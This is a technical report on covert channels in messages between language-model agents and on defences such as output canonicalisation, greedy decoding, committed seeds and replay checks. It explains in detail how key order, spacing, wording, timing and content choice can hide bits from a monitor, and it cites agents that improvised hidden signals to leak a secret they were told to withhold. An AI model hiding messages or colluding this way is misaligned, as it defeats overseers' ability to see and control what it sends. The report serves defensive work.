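# Output canonicalisation, deterministic sampling and format restrictions against covert channels

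## How free choices in a message carry hidden bits

A covert channel passes information through features of a message that were not meant to carry it. When two language-model agents exchange status reports, for example, the sender can choose the order of the fields, which of two equally suitable words opens a sentence, and whether to send the report now or a few seconds later. If the sender and receiver attach a meaning to each variant, the report also carries a hidden message, and a reader who checks only the plain message finds nothing wrong. Output canonicalisation, deterministic sampling and format restrictions defend against this by taking these choices away from the sender. Judging any of these defences requires knowing how many choices the sender had before it was applied and how many remain.

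The term "covert channel" comes from work on operating systems. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing back to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into storage that other programs can read, legitimate channels such as the bill that the owner must receive, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". His example of a covert channel was the load that a program puts on the machine, which a second program can detect from its own speed. Security engineers later counted storage leaks as covert channels too, and papers on language models tend to use the term whenever an ordinary-looking message carries hidden bits, which Lampson would have classed as abuse of a legitimate channel.

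Lampson's remarks on the bill apply almost unchanged to messages between agents. A program can encode private data in the bill it issues. He wrote that restricting the bill's form cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", while eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. The thorough remedy, which he named masking, lets the customer determine everything the program puts into the channel. For the bill, this means that the vendor publishes its prices and the customer works out the total. Where masking is too burdensome, he suggested limiting the leak and accepting what remains.

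Ten years later, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard illustration, the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in widely separated cells exchange letters carried by the warden's trustees. The warden reads every letter and lets through only those that look innocent. He allows the correspondence because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms because they need to plan an escape, so they have to hide a second message in letters he can read. Simmons called such a hidden path a subliminal channel. In a simple one, a sentence with an even number of words stands for 0 and a sentence with an odd number stands for 1. The warden cannot find the bit by studying what the sentence means. Printed forms with boxes to tick would be a better defence, because the prisoners could no longer choose how many words to write.

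### Tokens, temperature and the sampler

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software, meaning the programs that run the model and pick each token, turns these scores into probabilities and chooses one token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the usual formula for the probability of token i:

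p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the only candidates are two tokens whose logits differ by 1. The token with the higher logit has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, its probability approaches 100%, and the rule becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

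At temperatures above zero, the software samples each token. A common method lays the token probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudorandom number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. A starting value, called the seed, determines the pseudorandom numbers. In principle, the weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine the text, although hardware rounding differences occasionally change it.

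When two tokens were both reasonably likely, either one looks normal, so a reader cannot tell from the finished text whether a random number or a bit of secret data determined the choice.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists what the sender and receiver must share to use a code of this kind: the set of symbols, the encoding and decoding rules and, for more refined methods, the sampling temperature and some key material or randomness. It also separates what an agent knows through its parameters from what it knows through its context, the text it has been given. Two instances of one model share all of the first kind of knowledge. Running the same weights over the same text gives the same token probabilities, apart from rounding differences, so the receiver can work out where the sender had a real choice and where one token was all but certain.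 Shared weights also help when the parties have agreed on nothing in advance, because they must then arrive at the same convention independently, and two copies of one model are likely to make the same first guess.

The advantage is limited because a receiver needs the sender's prompt as well as its weights to compute exact probabilities, and can only approximate them if part of the prompt is missing. Software that holds the weights can do this computation, but a model that only reads and writes text has no access to the probabilities and would have to estimate them. Motwani and colleagues treat this ability to estimate as a separate capability to test.

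### Two senders

The same defence can be strong against one sender and useless against another, so it matters who is hiding the bits.

One possibility is that an intruder compromises the serving software but not the model. The model still computes its probabilities correctly, but the intruder controls the sampler and picks tokens that encode a secret. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) study this case in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. The server holds the weights and handles private prompts, so the intruder can leak either in answers that look ordinary. The intruder can also hide bits outside the choice of tokens, by reordering the keys of a data record, inserting spaces or delaying a message by two seconds. The defender can use a clean copy of the model to compute what the output should have been, and any bits hidden in the choice of tokens must appear as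 departures from that output.

The hidden signal can also come from the model itself. Its context contains something confidential, such as a password or the result of an investigation, and the model's own computation produces different wording depending on what that is. The serving software is unmodified, so a clean copy with the same prompt and seed produces the same wording, including the hidden signal, and the comparison that catches a corrupted server shows no difference. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheme addresses a malicious inference stack and gives no protection where a model reveals its weights as its intended behaviour. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) observed frontier agents improvising hidden signals to pass on a secret that they had been instructed to withhold.

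An intruder on the server can also target larger secrets than a model can, such as the weight file. A model with a secret in its prompt has at most a prompt's worth of data to leak, and often only a key, a name, or a yes or no. The model has less control over timing than the server software does, though it can change when its message is sent by writing more or less before it finishes.

### Counting the bits

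Suppose a sender can choose among M equally acceptable variants of a message. To convey n bits, the sender and receiver must assign a different variant to each of the 2^n possible n-bit strings. They can do this as long as 2^n is no larger than M, so the message can carry at most log2 M bits, rounded down. For example, a choice between two variants carries 1 bit, and a choice among sixteen carries 4.

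Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made this logarithm the basic measure of information, partly because it adds when independent choices combine. Adding one relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of states the bank can be in, which adds exactly 1 to the logarithm. Similarly, a message with M1 possible forms and M2 possible send times has M1 × M2 variants if the form and the time can be chosen independently. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the bits from the two choices add up.

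Capacity counts should include fractions of a bit, because a sender can use them by encoding across several messages. Six keys can be ordered in 720 ways, and log2 720 is about 9.49, so the key order of a single message can carry only 9 whole bits. Three messages together have 720³ combinations, about 373 million, which is enough for 28 bits, one more than three separate 9-bit codes would carry.

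Real alternatives are rarely equal. Say an agent normally opens its notes with one of four phrases, the first half of the time, the second a quarter, the other two an eighth each. A sender that used all four equally often could pass 2 bits per note. The two rare phrases would then turn up twice as often as usual, and a warden who kept a tally would notice. To stay inconspicuous the sender has to keep to the usual frequencies, and the limit is then the entropy:

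H = −Σ p log2 p

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain −log2 p as the surprise of an outcome with probability p, and entropy as the expected surprise. The most common phrase has a surprise of 1 bit, the next 2 bits, and the two rare ones 3 bits each. Weighted by their frequencies, these add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. By keeping to these frequencies to stay hidden, the sender gives up a quarter of a bit per note compared with the 2 bits that four equally likely phrases would carry. With M equally likely alternatives, every surprise is log2 M, so the entropy is also log2 M.

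The same calculation links temperature to leakage. For the two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the entropy is 0.84 bits at temperature 1 and 0.53 bits at temperature 0.5, and it goes to zero as decoding becomes greedy. Rinberg and colleagues base their bounds on the theorem that no scheme for hiding data can transmit more bits than the entropy of its output distribution. The theorem alone is not reassuring, because the best known schemes for language models embed nearly as many bits as the response has entropy.

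Capacity is the maximum number of hidden bits that a message or token can carry. It equals log2 M for M equally usable alternatives, or the entropy of the choice if the alternatives are not equally likely and the sender has to look normal. If a defence scrambles the choice in transit instead of removing it, Moskowitz and Kang use the mutual information, which is the entropy of the sender's input minus the uncertainty about it that remains once the receiver has seen the output. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) defines residual capacity, the capacity left after a defence, in the same terms. It is the mutual information between a random bit that the attacker embeds and a decoder's guess at that bit after the defence has transformed the message. Residual capacity is zero if the guess is independent of the bit. An estimate based only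 on the decoder's accuracy can still come out slightly above zero, because accuracy on a finite sample varies from 50% by chance. For example, an accuracy of 52% converts to about a thousandth of a bit.

Hidden bits also add up across messages. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a small checking program admits or rejects each agent message. By the paper's composition theorem, if each admitted message leaks at most a certain number of bits, given everything that came before it, the whole exchange leaks at most the sum of those numbers. This limit holds even if the sender adapts each message to the earlier ones. However, the limit grows with every message, so small leaks can add up to a large one over a long exchange.

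### A status message, line by line

Tailor lists the places where an agent's message can hold hidden bits: word choice, metadata, the arguments of tool calls, the way the software writes out a data structure, timing, and the choice among plans that would all work. An invented but ordinary example quantifies these choices. One agent sends another a status message with six labelled fields (keys) in any order, eight places where a space is optional, a free-text note of 100 tokens, and between 0 and 15 attached log lines. The message can go out in any of 16 time slots, and it reports four open issues, any of which may come first.

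| Free choice | Alternatives | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the six keys | 6! = 720 | 9.5 |
| Space or no space in eight places | 2^8 = 256 | 8 |
| Wording of the 100-token note | assumed 1 bit per token | 100 |
| Number of attached log lines | 16 | 4 |
| Time slot for sending | 16 | 4 |
| Issue listed first | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 127.5 |

A 256-bit encryption key therefore needs three messages. Two messages carry 254.98 bits, which is about one bit short, so a receiver who can test a key could do without the third message by trying both remaining candidates.

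The note makes up 78% of the total, but that share depends on the least certain assumption in the table, a round figure of one bit per token for prose with some freedom of wording. A sender that did not care how the text read could use any of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which gives about 17 bits per token. A cautious sender gets much less. In one of the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built, the corrupted server replaces the most probable token only where another is almost as probable, and the attack carried between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token on the four models they tried. At those rates the note holds 10 to 18 bits, the formatting makes up a much larger share of the total, and the key takes six or seven messages.

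The other lines are also upper limits, correct only if all 16 send times and all 16 quantities of log lines would look normal. If messages of this type nearly always include two or three log lines, a sender that wants to look normal gets about 1 bit from that choice, not 4. The bits from different choices can simply be added only if the choices are independent, which they are not when an agent attaches a log excerpt for whichever issue it lists first.

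These channels differ in what is lost by removing them. Key order and optional spaces mean nothing to the program that reads the message, so canonicalisation, which maps all equivalent forms to one standard form, can delete both without loss. Limits on length and timing can reduce the signal in log lines and send times, but they also remove some detail and add delay. The choice of which issue to put first is an example of content selection, in which the signal is carried by the choice among several acceptable things to say. Reformatting the message doesn't remove this signal, because all four issues are real and one of them has to come first.

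Corrupted software and the model itself can both use nearly all of these choices to send hidden bits. The software can reorder keys after the model has finished, or the model can write them in the chosen order itself. The software mostly controls the send time. The model can most easily use the choice of leading issue, because it decides what the message is about. If an intruder swapped two issues afterwards, the text would differ from what an honest copy of the model produces.

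### How much leakage is tolerable

At 127.5 bits per message, a sender can leak a small secret quickly but not a large file. If the sender writes one status message per second, the encryption key takes three seconds to send. A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, so it would take about 63 billion messages, or about 2,000 years.

Busy servers shorten the first figure enormously, which is why weight theft is a practical worry. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model on a server with enough traffic to leak it in about a day. Their checks cut the usable share of that traffic to below 0.5%, so the theft takes more than 200 days. They argue that this delay is a real defence because it gives an incident team time to find the intruder, and because a model that takes months or years to steal may be worth little by the time the last piece arrives. The same 200-fold cut would leave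 0.64 bits in each status message, so leaking a 256-bit key would take 402 messages. An agent that reports once a minute would send those in less than seven hours, and the key would still be just as valuable unless somebody had replaced it in the meantime.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested attacks, some of which move only a few hundredths of a bit per token and went undetected through 250 responses. They likewise conclude that such rates may slow the theft of a whole model enough, but do not prevent the loss of small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 85 notes of the length in the example.

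Moskowitz and Kang had met the difficulty thirty years earlier in secure databases, where engineers rated a covert channel by its capacity per unit of time. Their counterexample is a noiseless channel that keeps slowing down, so that the first bit takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Its average rate over an endless run is zero, which makes it harmless by the usual rating, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They proposed adding a "small message criterion" to capacity, in which the designer states what length of message matters, in how much time, and at what fidelity. A thief may have no use for a garbled tenth of a weight file, but a key with a few wrong bits is still close to the correct one.

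Some secrets take fewer bits than a cryptographic key. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces his discovery of these channels to 1978, when the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages were to carry digital signatures so that the Soviet side could check their authenticity, and the signatures turned out to have room for hidden information. Identifying one silo in 1,000 takes log2 1,000, or just under 10 bits. A cap of 10 bits per message would therefore make stealing a terabyte impractically slow, but a single message could still reveal a missile's location.

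## Fixing the decoding so that the sampler has no choice

The wording of the note held 100 of the 127.5 hidden bits in the status message, because the serving software can choose between several likely tokens at many positions. An operator can narrow that choice by fixing a low temperature. Greedy decoding removes it, and so does sampling under a committed seed, which someone other than the sender fixes and records before generation. These measures work against corrupted serving software but not against a model that has the secret in its context, because the model's probabilities can depend on the secret.

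### What a fixed temperature leaves open

Suppose an agent's note can continue with "fixed" or "resolved", and at temperature 1 the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. A temperature of T raises this ratio to the power 1/T, so it grows to 2.25 at temperature 0.5 and to about 58 at temperature 0.1. The last column of the table gives the number of such choices a sender would need to leak a 256-bit key while using each word at its usual frequency.

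| Temperature | "fixed" | "resolved" | Entropy (bits) | Choices needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 264 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 288 |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.12 | 2,056 |
| Greedy limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes only 8% of the capacity. The closer the two probabilities are, the less a lower temperature helps, and two tokens with equal logits carry 1 bit at any temperature above zero. A cautious sender also prefers to hide its bits in near-ties, as in one of the attacks by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues.

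The cap also holds only for an intruder who wants to go unnoticed. Whoever controls the sampler can ignore the temperature setting and write "resolved" whenever the code requires it. At temperature 0.1, a sampler that follows the setting picks that word about once in 59 such positions, so overuse is detectable in a long enough record, but a single use does not prove tampering.

Under greedy decoding, a single token that isn't the most likely one, such as "resolved", shows a departure from the rule, except in the rare cases where arithmetic noise changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. If two logits are exactly equal, the operator needs a further rule, such as choosing the token with the lower vocabulary index.

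### How a seed prescribes each token

A committed seed gives a checker the same certainty and keeps the 0.6/0.4 frequencies. Rinberg and colleagues describe how it works for the two samplers in common use. Hugging Face's software and Ollama, a program for running models locally, use inverse-transform sampling. This method lays the token probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a pseudorandom number u. The software computes u by hashing the seed and the token's position in the response.

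With "fixed" listed first, its segment runs from 0 to 0.6, and the segment for "resolved" runs from 0.6 to 1. If the hash gives u = 0.37, the token must be "fixed", and if it gives u = 0.83, "resolved". The position number is an input to the hash, so the next position gets a new u.

The serving program vLLM uses the Gumbel-max method, which draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. The software again derives these numbers from the seed and the position. It converts each number u into Gumbel noise, for which the usual formula is g = −ln(−ln u), and adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then selects the token with the highest sum.

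In the example, ln 0.6 is −0.51 and ln 0.4 is −0.92. If the seed yields noise of −0.19 for "fixed" and 1.03 for "resolved", the sums are −0.70 and 0.11, so the token must be "resolved". "Resolved" is chosen whenever its noise exceeds that of "fixed" by more than 0.41, the difference between the two logarithms. This happens in exactly 40% of draws, so the method reproduces the model's probabilities.

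Both methods give the same kind of result. Over many seeds, the notes contain "fixed" 60% of the time and "resolved" 40%, and a reader without the seed sees ordinary varied prose. Given the model, the prompt and the seed, only one token is correct, so the entropy of the choice falls from 0.97 bits without the seed to zero with it.

The seed does this only if the operator also fixes every other input to the calculation. Suppose u is 0.65. At temperature 1, "fixed" covers the range up to 0.6, so the sampler picks "resolved". At temperature 0.5, "fixed" covers the range up to 0.69, so the sampler picks "fixed". A server that could set the temperature for each message could therefore still choose the word. Token order also matters in inverse-transform sampling. With u at 0.37, listing "resolved" first would change the result from "fixed" to "resolved". The commitment therefore has to cover the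 temperature, the token order, the model version and any filter that discards unlikely tokens before sampling, such as top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, or top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a set total probability.

### Who chooses the seed, and when

*Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that a sender regains a covert channel if it can pick the seed or retry seeds until the output suits it. A component outside the sender, such as the gateway that passes requests to the model server, should therefore choose the seed. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a server of this kind logs every input and output, along with the seed, model release and code version, in a record that nobody can alter.

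The prompt should be final before the gateway draws the seed. An agent that knew the seed in advance could compute the output for several phrasings of its prompt and submit the one whose output encoded the bits it wanted to send. Similarly, in the formal game that Rinberg and colleagues use to measure leakage, the attackers make their preparations before the secret and the seed are drawn. The gateway then has to record the seed before the server produces its first token. If a request fails halfway, the rerun should use the same seed.

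The server must know the seed to sample, but the receiver need not. Rinberg and colleagues prove stronger limits on leakage when the receiver never learns the seed. They also consider the worst case, in which an outside accomplice writes the queries and chooses their seeds and temperatures. Even then, the server has only one correct token at each position, apart from noise, because the log records the accomplice's settings. One of their bounds also requires the hash to include the text so far, so that each random number depends on the preceding tokens.

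### Secrets in the model's context

Whether prescribed decoding protects a secret depends on where the secret is. Let X be the prompt, R the seed and S the secret.

If only the serving software knows S, such as another customer's prompt or a password in the server's memory, the prescribed output is a function g(X, R) of the prompt X and the seed R. A server that follows the rule therefore sends the same message whatever S is. The receiver learns nothing about S from the wording, provided that the seed does not depend on S. A gateway that draws the seed at random ensures this.

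Model weights are a special case because the correct output depends on them, so every correct output reveals a little about them. Prescribed decoding still makes theft through ordinary traffic less efficient, because a corrupted server can't choose which part of the weight file to send.

If S is in the model's context, the prescribed output is a function f(X, S, R), and fixing the decoding does not remove its dependence on S. For example, an auditing agent might know whether it found fraud, have instructions to keep the result confidential until Friday, and have to send a routine note before then. Under greedy decoding, its note begins "The review is complete" if it found fraud and "Review complete" if it did not. Both notes are true and neither mentions fraud. Each is the only output that greedy decoding allows in its context, so a replay shows no mismatch, but a receiver that knows the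 convention learns whether the agent found fraud.

The leak is the difference between two entropies:

I(S; Y | X, R) = H(Y | X, R) − H(Y | X, S, R)

Y is the output. The last term is the uncertainty about the note for someone who knows the prompt, the seed and the secret. Deterministic decoding makes it zero. The term before it is the uncertainty for someone who does not know the secret. If fraud and no fraud are equally likely, this uncertainty is 1 bit, so the note leaks 1 bit.

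Determinism can even make a faint signal clearer. Suppose the secret tilts the choice between "fixed" and "resolved" from 0.6/0.4 to 0.4/0.6, and both values of the secret are equally likely. The leak from a single token then depends on the decoding:

| Decoding | Bits the receiver learns |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1, receiver does not know the seed | 0.03 |
| Sampling at temperature 1, receiver knows the seed | 0.2 on average |
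| Greedy decoding | 1 |

A receiver without the seed can guess the secret from the word correctly 60% of the time. With the seed, it can work out u. The two distributions give different words only if u lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens a fifth of the time, and in those cases the word reveals the secret completely. This is another reason to keep the seed from the receiver. Under greedy decoding, the word changes with the secret every time.

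Greedy decoding prevents a leak when the secret shifts the probabilities too little to change the most probable token. If the secret moves the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9/0.1 to 0.8/0.2, ordinary sampling leaks about 0.014 bits per token and greedy decoding leaks nothing. But a model that has learned a convention with its receiver need not keep the shift that small. To stop such a model from signalling a secret, an operator has to keep the secret out of its context or limit what its messages can express.

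### Precedents in cryptography

Digital signatures posed the same problem decades earlier. In many schemes the signer draws a random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures. The signer can hide information in the choice among them, which makes it a subliminal channel of the kind Simmons found. In *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt responded with authentication and signing methods that he could prove free of such channels. He had treaty verification and international bank communications in mind.

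Some signature schemes leave the signer no choice, because each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015) proved in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* that an attacker who replaces the signing software for such a scheme still cannot forge signatures, as long as the corrupted software's signatures continue to pass verification. Only one signature passes for each message, so the corrupted software has to produce the same one that honest software would have produced.

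Very little freedom is enough to undo this protection. An earlier attack on randomised schemes needed about 7 random bits per signature. Ateniese and colleagues built one that needs only one bit, provided an observer can recover it from the signature. The corrupted software biases that bit, and after enough signatures the observer can reconstruct the signing key. The equivalent in a language model is one near-tie per message that the server may settle as it likes.

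Ateniese and colleagues also found that a deterministic signer is not always safe. Some schemes replace the random number with one that the signer calculates from its key and the message. An honest signer then gives the same signature every time, but the verifier would accept other signatures too, so corrupted software can still choose among them. A server set to temperature zero has the same weakness if nobody checks its output, because a reader will accept "resolved" as readily as "fixed". The protection comes from replaying the decoding and rejecting every token except the prescribed one.

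The guarantee for unique signatures also has an exception. Corrupted software can behave perfectly except on one secret trigger message, for which it outputs the key. Users are very unlikely to find the trigger by testing. Ateniese and colleagues could rule out harm from such software only when the attacker sees signatures on random messages and cannot submit the trigger.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) extended the idea from single signatures to whole exchanges between several parties. Its main example is poker played by exchanging encrypted messages, where two players can gain an unfair advantage by using the random numbers in those messages to tell each other their cards. Earlier work had proved that nobody can detect hidden messages once the traffic has a certain minimum amount of entropy, and that secure protocols need a lot of entropy. Lepinski and colleagues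 therefore aimed to prevent hidden messages instead of detecting them.

The protocol by Lepinski and colleagues puts all the randomness into an opening phase, before anyone has cards. Players can pass hidden messages during this phase, but only about things they could have told each other before the protocol started. Once the game begins, the protocol is deterministic, and every message goes to all players. The crucial property, which Lepinski and colleagues call "verifiable uniqueness", is that after a player has decided on a move, the honest players will accept exactly one message and will stop the game if they receive any other.

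Each player has to prove that its message is the right one without showing its cards. Cryptographers normally do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs need fresh random numbers, which would reopen the covert channel, so the protocol uses a kind with only one acceptable proof for each statement.

As with the seed of a language model, it matters who chooses the keys for these proofs. A player that chose its own key could tell an accomplice about it before the game, and the accomplice could then extract secrets from the proofs. In the protocol, each player's key depends on unpredictable strings that the other players hand over in sealed envelopes. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone receives one, so a player cannot use its own envelopes to pass on what it has just learned.

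The players can still signal through their legal moves. A player who announces which of five cards to replace picks one of 32 subsets, and so can send up to 5 bits. Lepinski and colleagues treat this signalling as part of the game, and their guarantee does not cover timing, winks or coughs. They also show that the players must make their moves in public. No collusion-free protocol exists for a variant of poker where the others learn only how many cards a player replaced.

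### What deterministic decoding costs

Greedy decoding can make text worse. Once a passage has repeated itself, the most probable continuation is often another repetition, and greedy decoding has no random draw to break the loop. In *Content generation parameters*, Google advises raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if the model never stops generating, and suggests a higher temperature if answers are too generic or too short. It considers low temperatures suitable for prompts that call for less open-ended replies.

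The advice is stronger for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* explains that Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default settings, for which Google optimised it. This is a developer's advice about its own models, not a measured comparison, so it doesn't show how much quality a particular agent would lose. A short status note with few open choices may lose very little.

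Committed seeds avoid this drawback because they work at any temperature. An operator that runs its own model can follow Google's advice to keep the temperature at 1.0 and still prescribe every token. But the operator has to generate, record and protect the seeds, which greedy decoding does not require.

Greedy decoding also rules out methods that depend on variety. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n answers to one question and keeps the best, as judged by a test or a scoring model. If a sampled program passes its tests 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes is 94%. Eight greedy attempts all produce the same program, so they are no more likely to succeed than one.

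With committed seeds, the gateway can issue eight seeds and get eight different programs, each with prescribed tokens. If the sender can choose which of the eight to send, it can hide log2 8, or 3 bits, in each message. The operator can prevent this by having a component outside the sender score all eight answers and select one by a published rule, such as taking the highest score and, in a tie, the earliest seed.

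For reasoning models, the decoding rule must cover the intermediate steps as well as the visible answer. A server that can freely choose tokens in the reasoning could steer it towards a particular conclusion and then decode the answer greedily, and someone who receives only the answer could not detect this. This particularly affects customers of commercial services. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 omits the reasoning text from its responses by default, and customers who ask for it receive a summary.

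### Commercial services

Anthropic and Google no longer let customers set the temperature on their newest models. Anthropic rejects any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 5. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it tells users to leave these settings out, and some values produce an error. It also says that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

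Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in July 2026, ignore custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list this among the changes that might break existing programs. The later Gemini 3.7 Flash also ignores custom values, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google plans to return an error for custom values in future model generations.

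Rejecting an unsupported sampling setting is more secure than silently ignoring it. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a request for temperature zero and answers at its default settings without warning, so an auditor who reads only the program's configuration would wrongly conclude that decoding was greedy. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for the same request, so the developer learns immediately that the setting was not applied.

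Google recommends that customers who want consistent output write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that guides the model's behaviour. Such rules can make the model's answers more alike, but they do not dictate which token to choose at each step, so they have no effect on an intruder who controls the sampler.

Google Cloud documents a seed setting, but promises only a best effort to return the same response to repeated requests. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's interface, which then accepted seeds, and found occasional differences between the outputs. A seed setting also falls short of a committed seed because the customer doesn't have the weights, so they can't calculate which token the seed should produce and have to trust the provider to calculate it.

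In practice, only whoever runs the model can use prescribed decoding. A provider can apply it on its own servers, and an organisation with an open-weight model can do so with vLLM or Hugging Face's software, both of which derive their random numbers from a seed. Everyone else can ask the provider what it checks and restrict the messages after they leave the model.

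## Replaying outputs to check that the prescribed tokens were sent

Greedy decoding and committed seeds prescribe a token at each position, but corrupted serving software can send a different one. Replaying the output on a trusted copy of the model can expose these changes, but it would catch all of them only if uncorrupted computers always produced the same numbers. Their results sometimes vary, and a careful sender can hide its changes among these ordinary differences.

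### The procedure

Rinberg and colleagues describe a replay system for a company that serves its own model. Besides the gateway, it needs a separate trusted server that holds the same weights. The check has six steps:

1. The gateway logs the prompt, output, seed and settings.
2. The trusted server picks logged messages at random and keeps its selection secret.
3. It runs the model once over the prompt and output together, and works out the prescribed token at each position.
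4. It compares these tokens with the ones that were sent and scores each difference.
5. It pools the scores over many messages, for example by user or by machine.
6. If the pooled score crosses a threshold, the security team investigates.

The trusted server runs the model over the logged output and computes, for each position, which token should have followed the logged tokens before it. If the server generated its own response instead, one harmless difference would spoil the rest of the comparison, because a text that begins "the cat sat on" continues differently from one that begins "the cat sat beside". Checking logged output is also faster than generating a response, since the model can process all positions in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts its throughput at three to five times that of generation.

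A replay therefore takes much less computing time than the original run when the prompt is short. If reading is four times as fast as writing, checking a long answer to a short question takes about a quarter as long as producing it. Agents often have long prompts and short outputs, so for them a replay takes relatively longer. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 100-token note, the original work equals reading 10,400 tokens and the replay equals reading 10,100, so checking every note nearly doubles the computing time.

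Replaying a random sample takes less computation than replaying every message. If 1% of messages carry hidden bits, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however large the total traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a sample of 12,460 is enough to include at least 100 such messages. Sampling works against weight theft, which needs a great many messages, but works badly against theft of an encryption key that fits into three. An operator that replays 1% of messages has only a 3% chance of checking any of those three, so to protect a key it has to replay every message before sending it.

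The system also depends on several trust assumptions. The gateway must log the outgoing text, because a corrupted server that kept its own log could record the prescribed output and send something else. To make later changes to the log detectable, Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing it in a hash tree, a structure that condenses the log into a short value. Other machines record this value, and if an entry is later altered, the recomputed value no longer matches. The sender must not be able to predict or influence which messages the trusted server checks, or control the random numbers used for sampling. The trusted server must run its code correctly and must not leak the weights itself, a risk the operator can reduce by letting it send out only its verdicts. The analysis also assumes that the sender has no side channels such as timing, and that every outgoing message answers an incoming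 one.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

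In a language model, such differences usually shift the logits very slightly. A shift can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied after the seed's random numbers have been added. This causes a benign mismatch, where the sent and replayed tokens differ because of arithmetic noise rather than tampering.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the noise comes mainly from changes in batch size. A server groups each request with others that arrive at about the same time. The kernels that run a language model, which are small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding of one user's request depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, but this isn't the main cause, because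 the kernels give identical results when they process an identical batch of requests.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect with the model Qwen3-235B. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

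Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of noise. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical change can alter which experts the model selects, and this can change the logits considerably. In some designs, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, so the selection for one request can also depend on the other requests in its batch.

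Karvonen and colleagues measured how often honestly generated tokens match the replayed ones when the hardware or software changes. For two dense models, which use all their weights for every token, about 99% of tokens matched in every honest set-up they tried. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, nearly 100% matched when the same type of processor and the same software produced and checked the text. The rate fell to 97% when a different type of processor had produced the text, and to 95% when different serving software had.

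An intruder is less likely to compromise both machines if the trusted server uses different hardware and software. Rinberg and colleagues mention an older code version or even ordinary processors as options. But each difference can add benign mismatches, which make a sender's deliberate ones harder to detect.

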